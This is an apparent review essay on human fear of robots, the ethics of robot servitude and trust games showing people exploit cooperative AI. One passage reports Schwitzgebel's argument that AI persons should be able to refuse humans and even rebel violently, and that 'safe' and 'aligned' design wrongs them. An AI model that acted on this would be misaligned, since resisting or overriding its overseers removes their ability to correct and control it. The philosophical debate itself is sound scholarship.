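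Yogeeswaran and colleagues studied appearance and ability together. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film featuring an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that clearly isn't a person. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting and chess, while others heard only that the robots could do these tasks.

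Among viewers who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android rated identity threat higher than those who saw NAO (4.56 against 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also rated the threat to jobs, resources and safety higher (4.88 against 4.25). Among viewers who heard no comparison with humans, ratings did not clearly differ between the two robots.

The android's looks affected ratings of the threat to jobs and safety, which is odd because a robot doesn't need to look human to replace a worker. Viewers in a pilot study rated the two robots as about equally able, so the effect probably doesn't come from people assuming that a more humanlike robot is more capable. More likely, people who feel that robots encroach on what makes humans special also come to see them as dangerous. Ratings of these two threats correlated at 0.65, so the questionnaires don't separate them cleanly.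 The experiment used only two robots, Geminoid and NAO, and some other difference between them could also be responsible.

These questionnaires ask mostly about threats to workers or to humanity. People deciding whether to accept a machine for themselves may care more about what it could do to them personally. In *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) asked 330 people about genetic screening in which the report was written either entirely by AI or by a doctor using AI. People were less willing to accept the report from AI alone. Worry about misuse of their personal data accounted for about 27% of the difference, and worry that the system would overlook what was particular to them accounted for another 12.5%. The threat to doctors' jobs accounted for only 8%. The study was about software, but the same worries could apply to a care robot.

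Zhou and colleagues' other experiment did involve robots, but fear explained little of people's reluctance to use them. They asked 446 people about surgery and told all of them that surgical robots were as accurate as specialists. Average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.47 for a human surgeon and 3.40 for a robot working autonomously. Nervousness, worry and fear together accounted for about 17% of that difference. Most of the reluctance must have come from something else, unless the three questions about anxiety missed much of what people felt.

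The research that Gray and colleagues review is mixed on whether robots actually threaten jobs overall. In Spanish manufacturing, firms that adopted robots increased net jobs by 10%. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.37%. Both results can be right, because a firm with robots may grow while its competitors shrink.

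Concern about status also affects how people feel about being replaced by robots. Gray and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred that a human, not a robot, take over somebody else's job, but preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own. The proposed reason is that people compare themselves less with a machine than with a human rival, so losing to a machine is less humiliating. Robots can apparently threaten the status of humans in general while hurting an individual's pride less than a human rival would.

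### Do stories teach people to fear robots?

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker, as the creature does in Mary Shelley's novel. Asimov was tired of that plot and preferred to treat robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards, like any other dangerous tool. In "Runaround" (1942), he set out three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

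Asimov's laws address the danger of robots, but he didn't assume that safe robots would end the fear. In his stories, many people on Earth still resent and fear robots that the laws prevent from harming them. The laws could even make a robot more alarming, because they put human safety above obedience and so let it disregard commands. Złotowski and colleagues described their more threatening robots as able to do the same. If the old woman asked for a lift while her hip was fractured, a robot that followed the laws would have to refuse.

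Yogeeswaran and colleagues note that most people have never interacted with a robot, so their beliefs about robots come largely from news and films. They suggest that films about androids at war with humans could explain why viewers in their experiment found a highly capable android so threatening, but they didn't test this. Their experiment does show that a few minutes of video can change people's opinion of robots in general, at least immediately afterwards. But the video looked like a documentary, and people may discount a story they know someone made up.

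Other evidence suggests that the eeriness, at least, doesn't come entirely from fiction. Strait and colleagues cite studies that found similar effects in infants and monkeys, which haven't seen films about robots. The infant studies are limited, since they measured only where babies looked and used very few figures. Still, film-makers could easily be choosing odd faces because audiences already find them disturbing, and plots about dangerous robots because audiences are already prepared to fear them.

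To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to assign people to watch different films, or none, and measure their fear weeks later. Until someone finds a lasting difference between the groups, the Frankenstein complex is better evidence of what people have feared than of the cause of that fear.

### Wanting and not wanting the same robot

Most of these experiments tested whether something makes people think worse of robots, but Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, tested whether autonomy makes people think both better and worse of them. Psychologists call it "ambivalence" when someone holds strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing. An autonomous robot could plausibly produce ambivalence because it acts without instructions, which saves its owner effort but also means that it makes decisions the owner would otherwise make.

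Stapels and Eyssel had 163 German university students read about VIVA, a home robot the height of a schoolchild. In one version VIVA waited for its owner to ask for music, and in the other it greeted her and suggested some. The students then listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. Stapels and Eyssel measured ambivalence as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative thoughts. A student with five of each scores 5, one with one of each scores 1, and one with five positive and no negative thoughts scores −2.5.

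The results on this measure did not support the prediction, with averages of 2.02 for the more autonomous robot and 2.12 for the less autonomous one. Students reported feeling slightly more torn about the more autonomous robot (4.27 against 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for how readily each student took to technology in general.

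The test was weak, though, because students barely noticed the difference in autonomy, rating the two versions 4.55 and 4.18 out of 7. They also liked the more autonomous VIVA better. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Złotowski and colleagues, because suggesting a playlist is very different from ignoring a command. Perhaps autonomy frightens people mainly when it threatens their control, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

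Students were ambivalent about both versions. On average they listed about three positive thoughts and three and a half negative ones, and the two often concerned the same feature. Some hoped VIVA would keep them from feeling lonely, while others feared it would lead them to neglect other people. Of the 576 negative entries, 143 were about privacy and data security, and only 22 described the robot itself as a threat, for example because it might become autonomous. Nearly three-quarters of the students were willing to meet VIVA in another study, but only 26% wanted to live with it.

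A scale with fear at one end and trust at the other cannot distinguish ambivalence from indifference. Someone with strong reasons for and against a robot would mark the middle, and so would someone who had hardly thought about it. Stapels and Eyssel cite earlier research in which attitudes that looked neutral on a two-ended scale turned out to be ambivalent when the researchers measured positive and negative attitudes separately.

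Positive and negative thoughts were also related to different kinds of trust. Students who listed more positive thoughts had more trust in VIVA's goodwill (a correlation of 0.27), but no more trust in its competence. Students who listed more negative thoughts had less trust in its competence (−0.28), but not reliably less in its goodwill. If positive and negative evaluations were opposite ends of one scale, each should have correlated with both kinds of trust.

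These results call for caution. The answer sheet had separate columns for positive and negative thoughts, which encourages people to fill in both. The correlations are small, and answers to the items within each trust questionnaire weren't very consistent. The negative thoughts also included concerns about power consumption, which aren't fear. But the practical point doesn't depend on the correlations. If the maker of the lifting robot guarantees that its camera stores no pictures, that removes one of the old woman's reasons to fear it but doesn't give her a reason to expect a safe lift.

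### Which fears respond to danger?

Some fears of robots concern things that could actually happen, such as injury, job loss, data theft or a robot that won't stop on command. People may misjudge how likely these are, but the maker or the law can do something about the hazards. In principle, such fear should fall when the hazard does, even if the robot looks the same, provided people find out about the change and believe it.

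A new head could stop a robot from seeming eerie without making it any safer. Unease about a robot that seems to feel also depends mostly on how the robot is presented, since a face or a few words of description are enough to produce it. Identity threat is a response to status, so making a robot safer may not relieve it. A more capable robot could make it worse by outperforming people at something they are proud of. This may be why the Finnish workers who thought highly of their own professional ability were less comfortable with robots.

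Fiction can increase either sort of fear. A film can exaggerate a real hazard, such as a machine that does not respond to its operator, or make a harmless machine look unsettling.

People can't always tell which sort of fear they have. Viewers of the android rated robots as more dangerous to jobs and safety, even though the main change was in the robot's appearance. So if an old woman stiffens as her robot approaches and says it isn't safe, she may be sincere but mistaken about what frightens her. To find out, the robot's maker would have to try slower arms and a different face separately and see which calms her.

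## Why are robots thought of as slaves, and should they be?

People imagined machines doing the work of slaves long before anyone used the word "robot". In the *Politics*, Aristotle treats a slave as a kind of living tool and writes that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre on their own. Navon (2021) quotes this passage in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* and adds that people have imagined automata as slaves ever since. Modern writers reverse Aristotle's comparison by likening tools to enslaved people, which raises the question, one he had no reason to ask, of whether a tool could mind being used this way.

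The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave robots their name in *R.U.R.* (1920), a play about a company that manufactures artificial workers. The word comes from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or forced labour, and Čapek credited his brother Josef with suggesting it. The play's robots have artificial flesh and look like people, so they are closer to manufactured humans than to factory machines. They rebel against their human masters.

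Most robot stories since then have mixed the wish for intelligent servants with guilt about having them, as the philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2011). He thinks the guilt often appears as fear that the servants will be miserable enough to revolt. If he is right, some of the fear of robots comes from their servitude.

Petersen's explanation is somewhat plausible, because people expect a revolt only from something that could resent its position. An old woman who thinks of her lifting robot as a hoist may fear that it will drop her, but not that it will take revenge. Gray and Wegner's experiment is consistent with this, since readers were more disturbed by a computer that could feel than by one that could plan. But Gray and Wegner didn't ask about guilt or revolt, and Petersen is interpreting fiction, where a revolt also makes a better plot than peaceful service.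 When German students listed their worries about a home robot, very few mentioned the robot itself as a threat.

A similar conflict exists outside fiction. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) contrasts the stated aim of building ever smarter machines with people's hopes for ever better slaves. A robot that understands a muttered complaint is a more useful servant than one that needs typed commands, but it also seems more like someone who could have complaints of its own.

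### Did slavery teach the West to fear robots?

The technologist Joi Ito connects Western fear of robots with slavery in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. His essay makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

Ito starts from the claim that the Japanese accept robots more easily than Westerners do. Researchers have tested this and found mostly small, inconsistent differences. Ito also claims that Shinto makes acceptance easier, partly because its followers don't regard humans as particularly special. The study by Spatola and colleagues supports this only indirectly.

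The rest of Ito's argument is historical. He writes that people learned from farming that they could own nature, and that the idea of humanity as a special class allowed them to oppress whatever they placed outside it, including other people. Large-scale slavery followed, and slaveholders feared that the people they oppressed would overthrow them. Ito wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and whether it now feeds the Western fear of robots. He offers this as speculation and cites no survey or experiment to support it.

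The religious part of that speculation is doubtful. Roman slaveholders had good reason to fear a revolt when Spartacus led one in 73 BC, before Christianity existed. The link between slavery and robots is harder to check, but Hexagon's poll offers little support for it. Worry about robots was practically the same in Brazil and the United States, which both had plantation slavery on an enormous scale, as in China, which did not. A comparison of three countries can't settle the matter, since Chinese adults may worry for other reasons. Ito could also reply that the fear now spreads through films, whatever a country's own history. But Japanese audiences watch many of the same films, so he would still have to explain why they don't share it.

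Ito's moral conclusion doesn't depend on this history. He thinks that replacing oppressed humans with oppressed machines would leave a bad social order in place, and that abusing robots would teach children to accept it.

### Bryson's case for owning robots

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, thinks that the greater danger lies in treating robots too much like people. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, uses "robot" broadly enough to include a digital assistant that listens and talks, but her argument applies equally to machines with bodies. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

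1. People design, build and own robots, and they determine robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how robots learn.
2. Responsibility for what a tool does belongs to the people who make and operate it.
3. People who regard robots as persons or companions tend to misplace that responsibility, and to give robots time and money that would be better spent on humans.
4. Servants are useful, and a robot can be a servant without being a person, so nobody has to suffer for the benefit.
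5. Therefore companies should build and sell robots as servants that people own, and the law should treat them that way.

The second premise is the strongest. If the lifting robot drops the old woman, a manufacturer that saved money on the motor can conveniently say "the robot made a mistake". Bryson makes the same point about military robots. She compares blaming one to calling the guards at Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, "bad apples", when the commanders who created the conditions there were also responsible.

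Bryson's evidence for the third premise is weaker. She describes an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to arrange a taxi to the airport. The passenger has lost someone who would have taken responsibility, but not because anyone mistook a machine for a person. Her work in the 1990s on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all provides a better example. Well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. This shows how readily people feel they owe a robot something, but not that they then neglect other people. Bryson also accepts that an emotional attachment to a robot may benefit some isolated people.

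Bryson says manufacturers must make robots to which owners owe nothing. Robots should have mass-produced bodies and memories backed up elsewhere, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. She also says robots should not look human if makers can avoid it. She sees no reason to program a robot to suffer, even if that were possible, because it could report damage to its owner without minding it.

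The word "slave" undermines Bryson's argument. She notes that slaves are normally people someone owns, and explains that she means "servants you own". But readers may well still picture a person in chains, which is the mistake she wants to prevent. Navon, citing a later paper by Bryson, reports considerable pushback against the title of Bryson's 2010 chapter because of the lasting harm left by human slavery. The chapter itself contains a better comparison for people who dislike the idea of servants. Bryson suggests that a robot whose only goals come from its owner is an extension of the owner's mind and abilities.

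Ownership and design also don't settle what people owe to the thing they own. People own dogs, and breeders shape what dogs want, yet owners still have duties to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if people created a being that resembled a human in every morally relevant way, they would probably owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they made it. Bryson is arguing for robots that lack those qualities, so this doesn't refute her. But her conclusion then depends on what robots are like, and not only on who made them.

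### A robot that loves laundry

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that are both persons and servants, which Bryson opposes. By "person" he means a being with the moral standing of a human, whatever its body is made of. The robots he considers "desire, by design, to do tasks humans find unpleasant or inconvenient". His usual example is a robot that loves doing laundry.

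Petersen agrees that enslaving such a robot would be wrong, but he argues that slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and this robot wants to work. Its makers must give it that desire when they create it, because changing an existing person's desires would be wrong. Nobody may own the robot. A family could pay for its creation, as parents pay an obstetrician, but would have to let it leave if it lost interest in laundry. If laundry became unnecessary, Petersen says, people should dirty some clothes anyway to give the robot something to wash.

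His main argument is that intelligent beings can have very different desires. Breeders shaped Labradors to enjoy fetching, and letting a Labrador fetch doesn't wrong it. If the dog were as clever as a person but still loved fetching, letting it fetch wouldn't obviously wrong it either. Humans would find such a life dull because evolution gave them other tastes.

The standard objection is that the same argument would allow companies to engineer humans who love menial work, like the Delta caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen also finds this repugnant, but thinks it is hard to explain why it is wrong in a way that would make building the robot wrong too. Engineering Deltas may be wrong because it diverts humans from their natural way of life, but robots have no natural way of life. It may instead be wrong because the Deltas' lives are poorer than the lives those people could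 have had. But the laundry robot could not have had a better life, because a robot designed to love sculpture would have been a different robot.

Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, which arises when an apparently harmful choice also determines who will exist, so that nobody is left worse off than they would otherwise have been. Petersen accepts that making a sculptor may be better than making a launderer, but asks what would be wrong with making both. He argues that if it is wrong to add a contented but limited life to the world, it is also wrong to let dolphins breed.

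Petersen admits that this answer is a step toward what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, because it allows people to add such lives. According to that conclusion, some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Petersen has no solution, and says that nobody else has a good one either.

### Is a willing servant still wronged?

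Bartek Chomanski, another philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that willing servants might be autonomous and that building them might do more good than harm. He objects to the designers' attitude, arguing that someone who gives a rational being one overwhelming desire so that it will do his chores is too ready to steer another's choices. Chomanski calls this manipulativeness and considers it a vice in Aristotle's sense.

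The objection doesn't need a victim, so it avoids the nonidentity problem. It also answers Petersen's 2007 complaint that calling the design of servants "vicious" explains nothing unless one can say why it is vicious. Its weakness is that parents steer their children too, and Chomanski concedes that any line between acceptable and excessive influence may be arbitrary. In his later paper, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…*, he argues that the wrongness of building such servants is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime.

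Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) are more concerned about what the servant thinks of itself. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they expect companies to be tempted to build servants that would cheerfully die for their makers' benefit. They propose that any AI with the same moral standing as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than its makers'. Their argument covers software as well as robots.

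*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives the example of a being with human intelligence and emotions that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. Even if it does so gladly, it has badly misjudged what its life is worth. Less extreme servants make the same mistake if they always put human wishes above their own interests.

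A defender of Petersen's view could point to a human who happily chooses to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel replies that this person should have had a childhood in which to try out other values, and can still quit. He describes a man who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys talking to professors, and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. The man serves others for a living but wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. A robot like him would be an equal, and its makers couldn't count on it to always put humans first.

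The disagreement is therefore about whether self-respect matters for someone who would never miss it. Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine giving a contented servant a proper sense of its own worth while changing as little else as possible, and expects them to agree that this improves the world. He admits that the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share this intuition. A classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants.

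Schwitzgebel's view also changes how one should think about the revolt in *R.U.R.*, because he holds that artificial persons should be able to rebel, even violently, if humans oppress them badly enough. On this account, makers who prevented any possibility of revolt would wrong them further.

### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that willing servants would lack full autonomy, or self-government, even if they were happy and free to leave. His main example is an AI whose basic desire is to serve. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat, so all its desires derive from someone else's. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the AI, she still has some desires of her own.

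This doesn't apply as well to Petersen's laundry robot, which loves clean clothes for their own sake and might keep washing them even if nobody needed them. For that robot, Bales has to rely on a separate argument about how it was made. Its makers chose its desires to suit themselves and so treated it as a tool, which he thinks impairs its autonomy whatever those desires are.

Petersen's papers came out before the replies by Chomanski, Schwitzgebel and Garza, and Bales, but the 2011 paper contains a response to this argument. Petersen imagines that natural selection eventually produces humans who enjoy nothing more than helping others, and argues that they would be as free as people are now. If a machine then built a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them, it would be strange to call the copy less free.

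Bales thinks history can make such a difference. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing graduate student, to make her mind resemble that of the industrious Ann. Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now think alike. The example shows that history can matter, but Beth's case isn't a close match for the robot's. The dean overrode desires Beth already had, and Petersen condemns that too, but the laundry robot had no earlier desires to override. Bales still needs the claim that creating someone to serve one's own purposes is disrespectful in itself. Many people will find that plausible, but it is close to what he set out to prove.

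He has a better reply to the nonidentity problem, based on a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer that life to never existing, yet the couple surely act wrongly. So an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. The enslaved child would presumably want to be free, while a laundry robot wouldn't want to stop its work, so the case doesn't show that making the robot is wrong. But it does mean that Petersen can't defend the robot's makers merely by pointing out that the robot would otherwise not exist.

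Bales answers the Labrador example by saying that dogs have many desires unrelated to human wishes, and often want to keep fetching long after their owners are tired of throwing. Dogs are also less sophisticated than people, so respecting a dog's autonomy requires less.

Neither philosopher is certain. Petersen says he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy" about his conclusion, and he recommends a wide margin for error because people would have strong financial reasons to believe him. Bales worries that he may be projecting a human need for independence onto beings that wouldn't share it.

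### What owning a servant does to the owner

Treating a robot as a slave might harm its owner, even if the robot has no feelings to hurt. Navon raises this problem about "mindless humanoids", his term for robots that look and behave somewhat like people but have no consciousness. He cites Immanuel Kant's view that a man who shoots his dog once it can no longer work does no wrong to the dog but damages his own humanity. Navon also quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in the United States, on how slaveholding changed his mistress. She was kind at first and had "bread for the hungry", but she became fierce once she accepted that she must treat him as property.

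Navon bases a model for owning robots on the work of Maimonides, a medieval Jewish philosopher. Although the religious law of his time permitted slavery, Maimonides urged masters to share every dish with their slaves, speak to them calmly and listen to their complaints. Navon rejects all human slavery but would extend the same courtesy to robots. In Navon's view, owners should say "please" and "thank you" to a robot and never shout at it or hit it, but they should also remember that it is property. The courtesy protects the owner's character, and remembering that the robot is property is meant to stop the owner from treating it as a friend or putting its interests above a human's.

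Douglass's account is powerful evidence about slavery but weaker evidence about robots, because his mistress had to suppress her sympathy for a human being who wanted to be free. Navon himself points out that a machine built to obey would never give its owner occasion to impose her will. The remaining worry is that a person who gets used to instant obedience at home will expect it from everyone else. Petersen thinks people can tell the difference, just as they don't conclude from one person's love of haggis that everybody likes it. Neither Navon nor Petersen provides the experiments needed to find out whether rudeness to robots spreads to humans.

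Good manners toward a robot could also have the effect Bryson fears, because someone who thanks the lifting robot every morning may find it harder to remember that it is a machine. Bryson doesn't mind people naming or petting their robots, as long as most people understand what robots are, so she and Navon may differ less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Arguments about different machines

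Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the fact that these writers are discussing different kinds of robot.

| Author | Robot under discussion | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson | A machine without interests of its own | Build only this kind, and sell it as a servant |
| Navon | A humanlike machine without a mind | Own it, but treat it courteously |
| Petersen | A person who wants to serve | Building it may be permissible, if it is free to leave |
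| Schwitzgebel | A person | Give it self-respect and the ability to refuse, or don't build it |
| Bales | A being with moral status and a human's intelligence | Avoid making it a willing servant, other things being equal |

Schwitzgebel and Bales mostly agree with Bryson about machines without interests, although her title sounds like the position they attack. Schwitzgebel says that a fully obedient AI is fine if it lacks whatever gives humans their moral standing, and Bales would also accept an AI servant without moral status. Bryson thinks it would be wrong to build robots to which people owed the same duties as to a person. Petersen disagrees with all three, because he would allow a robot to be both a person and a dedicated servant.

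A more serious disagreement is about what makers can know. Bryson writes as though a robot will have no interests unless its makers put them there. That was a reasonable assumption about a robot whose engineers wrote every rule. She also rightly holds people responsible for robots that learn their own goals, but a maker can be responsible for a machine without knowing whether it can suffer. Schwitzgebel expects no answer to that question within twenty years, and calls even a century optimistic.

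Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend that nobody build an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral standing as a human. Otherwise, they warn, people might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing, or might enslave beings who deserve the same consideration as anyone else. This is close to Bryson's reason for wanting robots that nobody would hesitate to leave in a burning building. She trusts makers to produce such robots, while Schwitzgebel and Garza want makers to stop if they can't tell whether they have succeeded.

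Bryson's advice is easy to follow when building a robot that lifts an old woman out of bed. The job calls for strength, balance and a reliable way to stop, and none of these obviously requires the ability to feel. If the maker adds a sad face and a voice that sighs when she asks for a second lift, the woman may feel guilty about asking, and perhaps wonder whether the robot resents her.

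## Do people treat fairly the machines they trust?

People often deal with machines that belong to someone else, as when a driver meets a driverless car where the road narrows or a visitor meets a hospital robot in a corridor. If the machine reliably gives way, a person can both trust it and take advantage of it. Behavioural economists study conflicts like this with games played for small sums of money. Most of the machines in these games are programs without bodies, so the results apply to robots only by analogy.

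### Thirty points or seventy

In the trust game, two players who can't talk to each other make one decision each. The first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or she can trust the second player, who then decides how the game ends. If he returns her trust, both get 70 points. If he abuses it, he gets 100 and she gets nothing. They play only once, so he has no reason to fear revenge or a bad reputation.

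Suppose he returns her trust with probability *p*. Trusting him then earns her 70*p* points on average, while stopping guarantees her 30. Trusting earns her more on average if *p* is above 30/70, or about 43%. A cautious player would want better odds, since trusting could leave her with nothing.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with 1,975 Americans recruited online. In the first, 403 people played the trust game for two cents a point. The researchers told each player whether the partner was another person or an AI. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and the researchers described it as being developed to respond to outcomes much as humans do.

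As first movers, 78% of players trusted the AI and 74% trusted a human. Only 55% predicted that the AI would return their trust, but a player can reasonably trust it while expecting betrayal. Someone who sees a 45% chance that the AI will return trust should still take the risk, because 45% is above the break-even point. The AI returned trust about 75% of the time, as people had, so the players' trust was well placed.

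Among second movers, 75% returned the trust when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when the AI had. They had expected the AI to trust them about as often as a human would (83% versus 79%), and they knew that it had before they chose, so low expectations can't explain the difference. This tendency to take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person is called algorithm exploitation.

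The first and second movers were different people, however, so the trust game doesn't show anyone abusing a machine they had trusted themselves. Another of the nine experiments does. Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the first player chooses whether to trust, the second chooses whether to be kind, and the first then chooses between an equal split and taking everything. The second player gains nothing by being kind and risks losing everything. Of the players who faced an AI, 91% began by trusting it. The AI was kind to 51 of them, and 40 of those then took everything. With human partners, 28 of 49 did. People weren't especially fair to each other in this game, but they were clearly less fair to the machine.

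### Greed without much guilt

Karpus and colleagues tested whether people simply enjoy beating machines, using a game called Stag Hunt in which two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 and leaves the partner with nothing, so she wins but halves her own score. The cooperation rate was 80% with the AI and 86% with humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. People took advantage of the machine when they gained by it, but showed no clear sign of giving up points just to beat it.

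The players in these experiments also didn't treat the AI like a member of a rival group. People usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but the players expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans.

A lack of guilt fits the results better. After the three-decision game, players who had exploited a kind AI reported much less guilt than those who had exploited a kind human. In the pooled American data from the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which both players choose at once and each gains by defecting), average guilt on a scale from 0 to 6 was 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. Both averages are low, but the second probably leaves out people who would have felt very guilty about exploiting a human, because they didn't do it.

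Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people don't see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. When a person cooperates, her partner may feel that he owes her the same because she has resisted the temptation to be selfish, whereas a program may seem to have had no such temptation. This explanation is plausible, but none of the nine experiments tested it directly.

Whether exploiting the AI was unfair is also debatable. In most of these experiments its points were worth nothing to anyone, and the dispute about robot servitude is partly about whether a machine without feelings can be wronged. In some versions the AI's earnings went to an institution it represented, and players still exploited it in the trust game. But an unnamed institution is a weak substitute for a person who visibly loses out. For example, a visitor who keeps stepping in front of a care robot, knowing that it will always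 stop, may take nothing from the robot but keeps the old woman waiting for it in bed longer.

### Do the Japanese treat machines more fairly?

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. As first movers, 79% of the Japanese trusted the AI, about the same as in the United States. As second movers, 56% returned the AI's trust and 66% returned a human's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

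The researchers conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, but their evidence is too weak to show this. They calculate that a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one they observed across the two games. Their data do support the weaker conclusion that the Japanese exploited the AI less than Americans did in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese cooperated with humans and the AI at almost the same rate (41% and 42%), while Americans cooperated more with humans (49%) than with the AI (36%). However, this contrast between the two countries was too uncertain to rely on.

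Japanese and American players differed more clearly in their feelings. Japanese players who had exploited the AI reported average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans, and felt about as bad as Japanese players who had exploited a human. They also felt less happy and less victorious about it than Americans did. Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the study can't establish this because the researchers measured guilt only after the game. Karpus and colleagues add that Japanese players may have thought more about their own reputation, or about some human who might benefit from the AI's points.

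Results from Britain make it harder to explain the difference as one between Japan and the West. *In bot we trust* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) had 539 people play as second movers for the same number of points. Of those who faced a human, 58% returned the trust, compared with 42% of those who faced a bot. The British gap of 16 percentage points is much closer to the Japanese gap of 10 than to the American gap of 41. The comparison is rough, because the British study described the machine differently and paid the bonus only to players drawn in a lottery. But the study replicates the main finding in another country and with a larger sample.

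The British players also completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, but their answers had no significant relationship with whether they returned the bot's trust. Players who scored high on honesty and humility returned trust more often to humans and bots alike, so they too tended to treat the bot worse than a human. A survey showing that people like machines is therefore weak evidence of how fairly they will treat one.

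### Should a machine trust people?

Suppose a program plays first and its only goal is to earn points. Stopping earns it 30 points. If it trusts a person instead, it earns on average 70 points multiplied by the rate at which that person's group returns a machine's trust. It should therefore trust a group only if that rate is above 43%.

| Second movers | Returned a human's trust | Returned a machine's trust | Average points for a human who trusts | Average points for a machine that trusts |
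|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 46 | 39 |
| Britain | 58% | 42% | 41 | 29 |
| United States | 75% | 34% | 53 | 24 |

The program would earn more by trusting the Japanese players and by stopping at once with the Americans. With the British, it would earn almost exactly the same either way. A human first mover would do best with the Americans, who were the fairest of the three groups to other people and the least fair to the machine.

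The samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely. Only 77 Americans had the chance to return the AI's trust, so the true American rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 44%, a range that ends just above the break-even point. The British rate could easily be above or below that point.

People would also lose if a machine stopped trusting them. An American second mover earns about 90 points on average when facing a machine that always trusts (34% take 70 and 66% take 100), but 30 when facing one that has learned not to trust. Karpus and colleagues warn that this could happen outside the laboratory, since machines that learn from dealing with people may learn to cooperate less. They add that people may find it easier to exploit AI if they are promised that it will always be benevolent.

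### Real losers and newer chatbots

The American and Japanese results come from single encounters in which participants could win at most about two dollars. Larger stakes might increase the temptation to cheat, or make people think harder about their choices. The data also date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, when few people had held a proper conversation with a machine.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions on behalf of real people, who kept the winnings. The 2,905 players in the main experiment therefore knew that cheating the machine meant taking money from a person. They still returned slightly less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. They also offered the person ChatGPT represented a slightly smaller share when dividing money, and said they cared less about equality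 when an AI was deciding for the other person. Some of the unfairness toward machines evidently falls on the people they represent.

Unlike the earlier American players, these players were also less willing to trust the machine. As first movers, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues asked each player to decide separately for a human and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged comparison, whereas each of Karpus's players faced only one kind of partner. The finding that people trust machines as readily as humans in these games is therefore less certain than the finding that they return a machine's trust less often.

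When players didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward a person. A company could exploit this by disguising its machines as people, but Karpus and colleagues warn that people who suspect any stranger might be a machine could start treating real humans worse.

Letting people chat with a machine may be a more honest way to get them to cooperate with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Without communication, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with the model about eight percentage points more often than with a human, though this gap had faded by the last few games.

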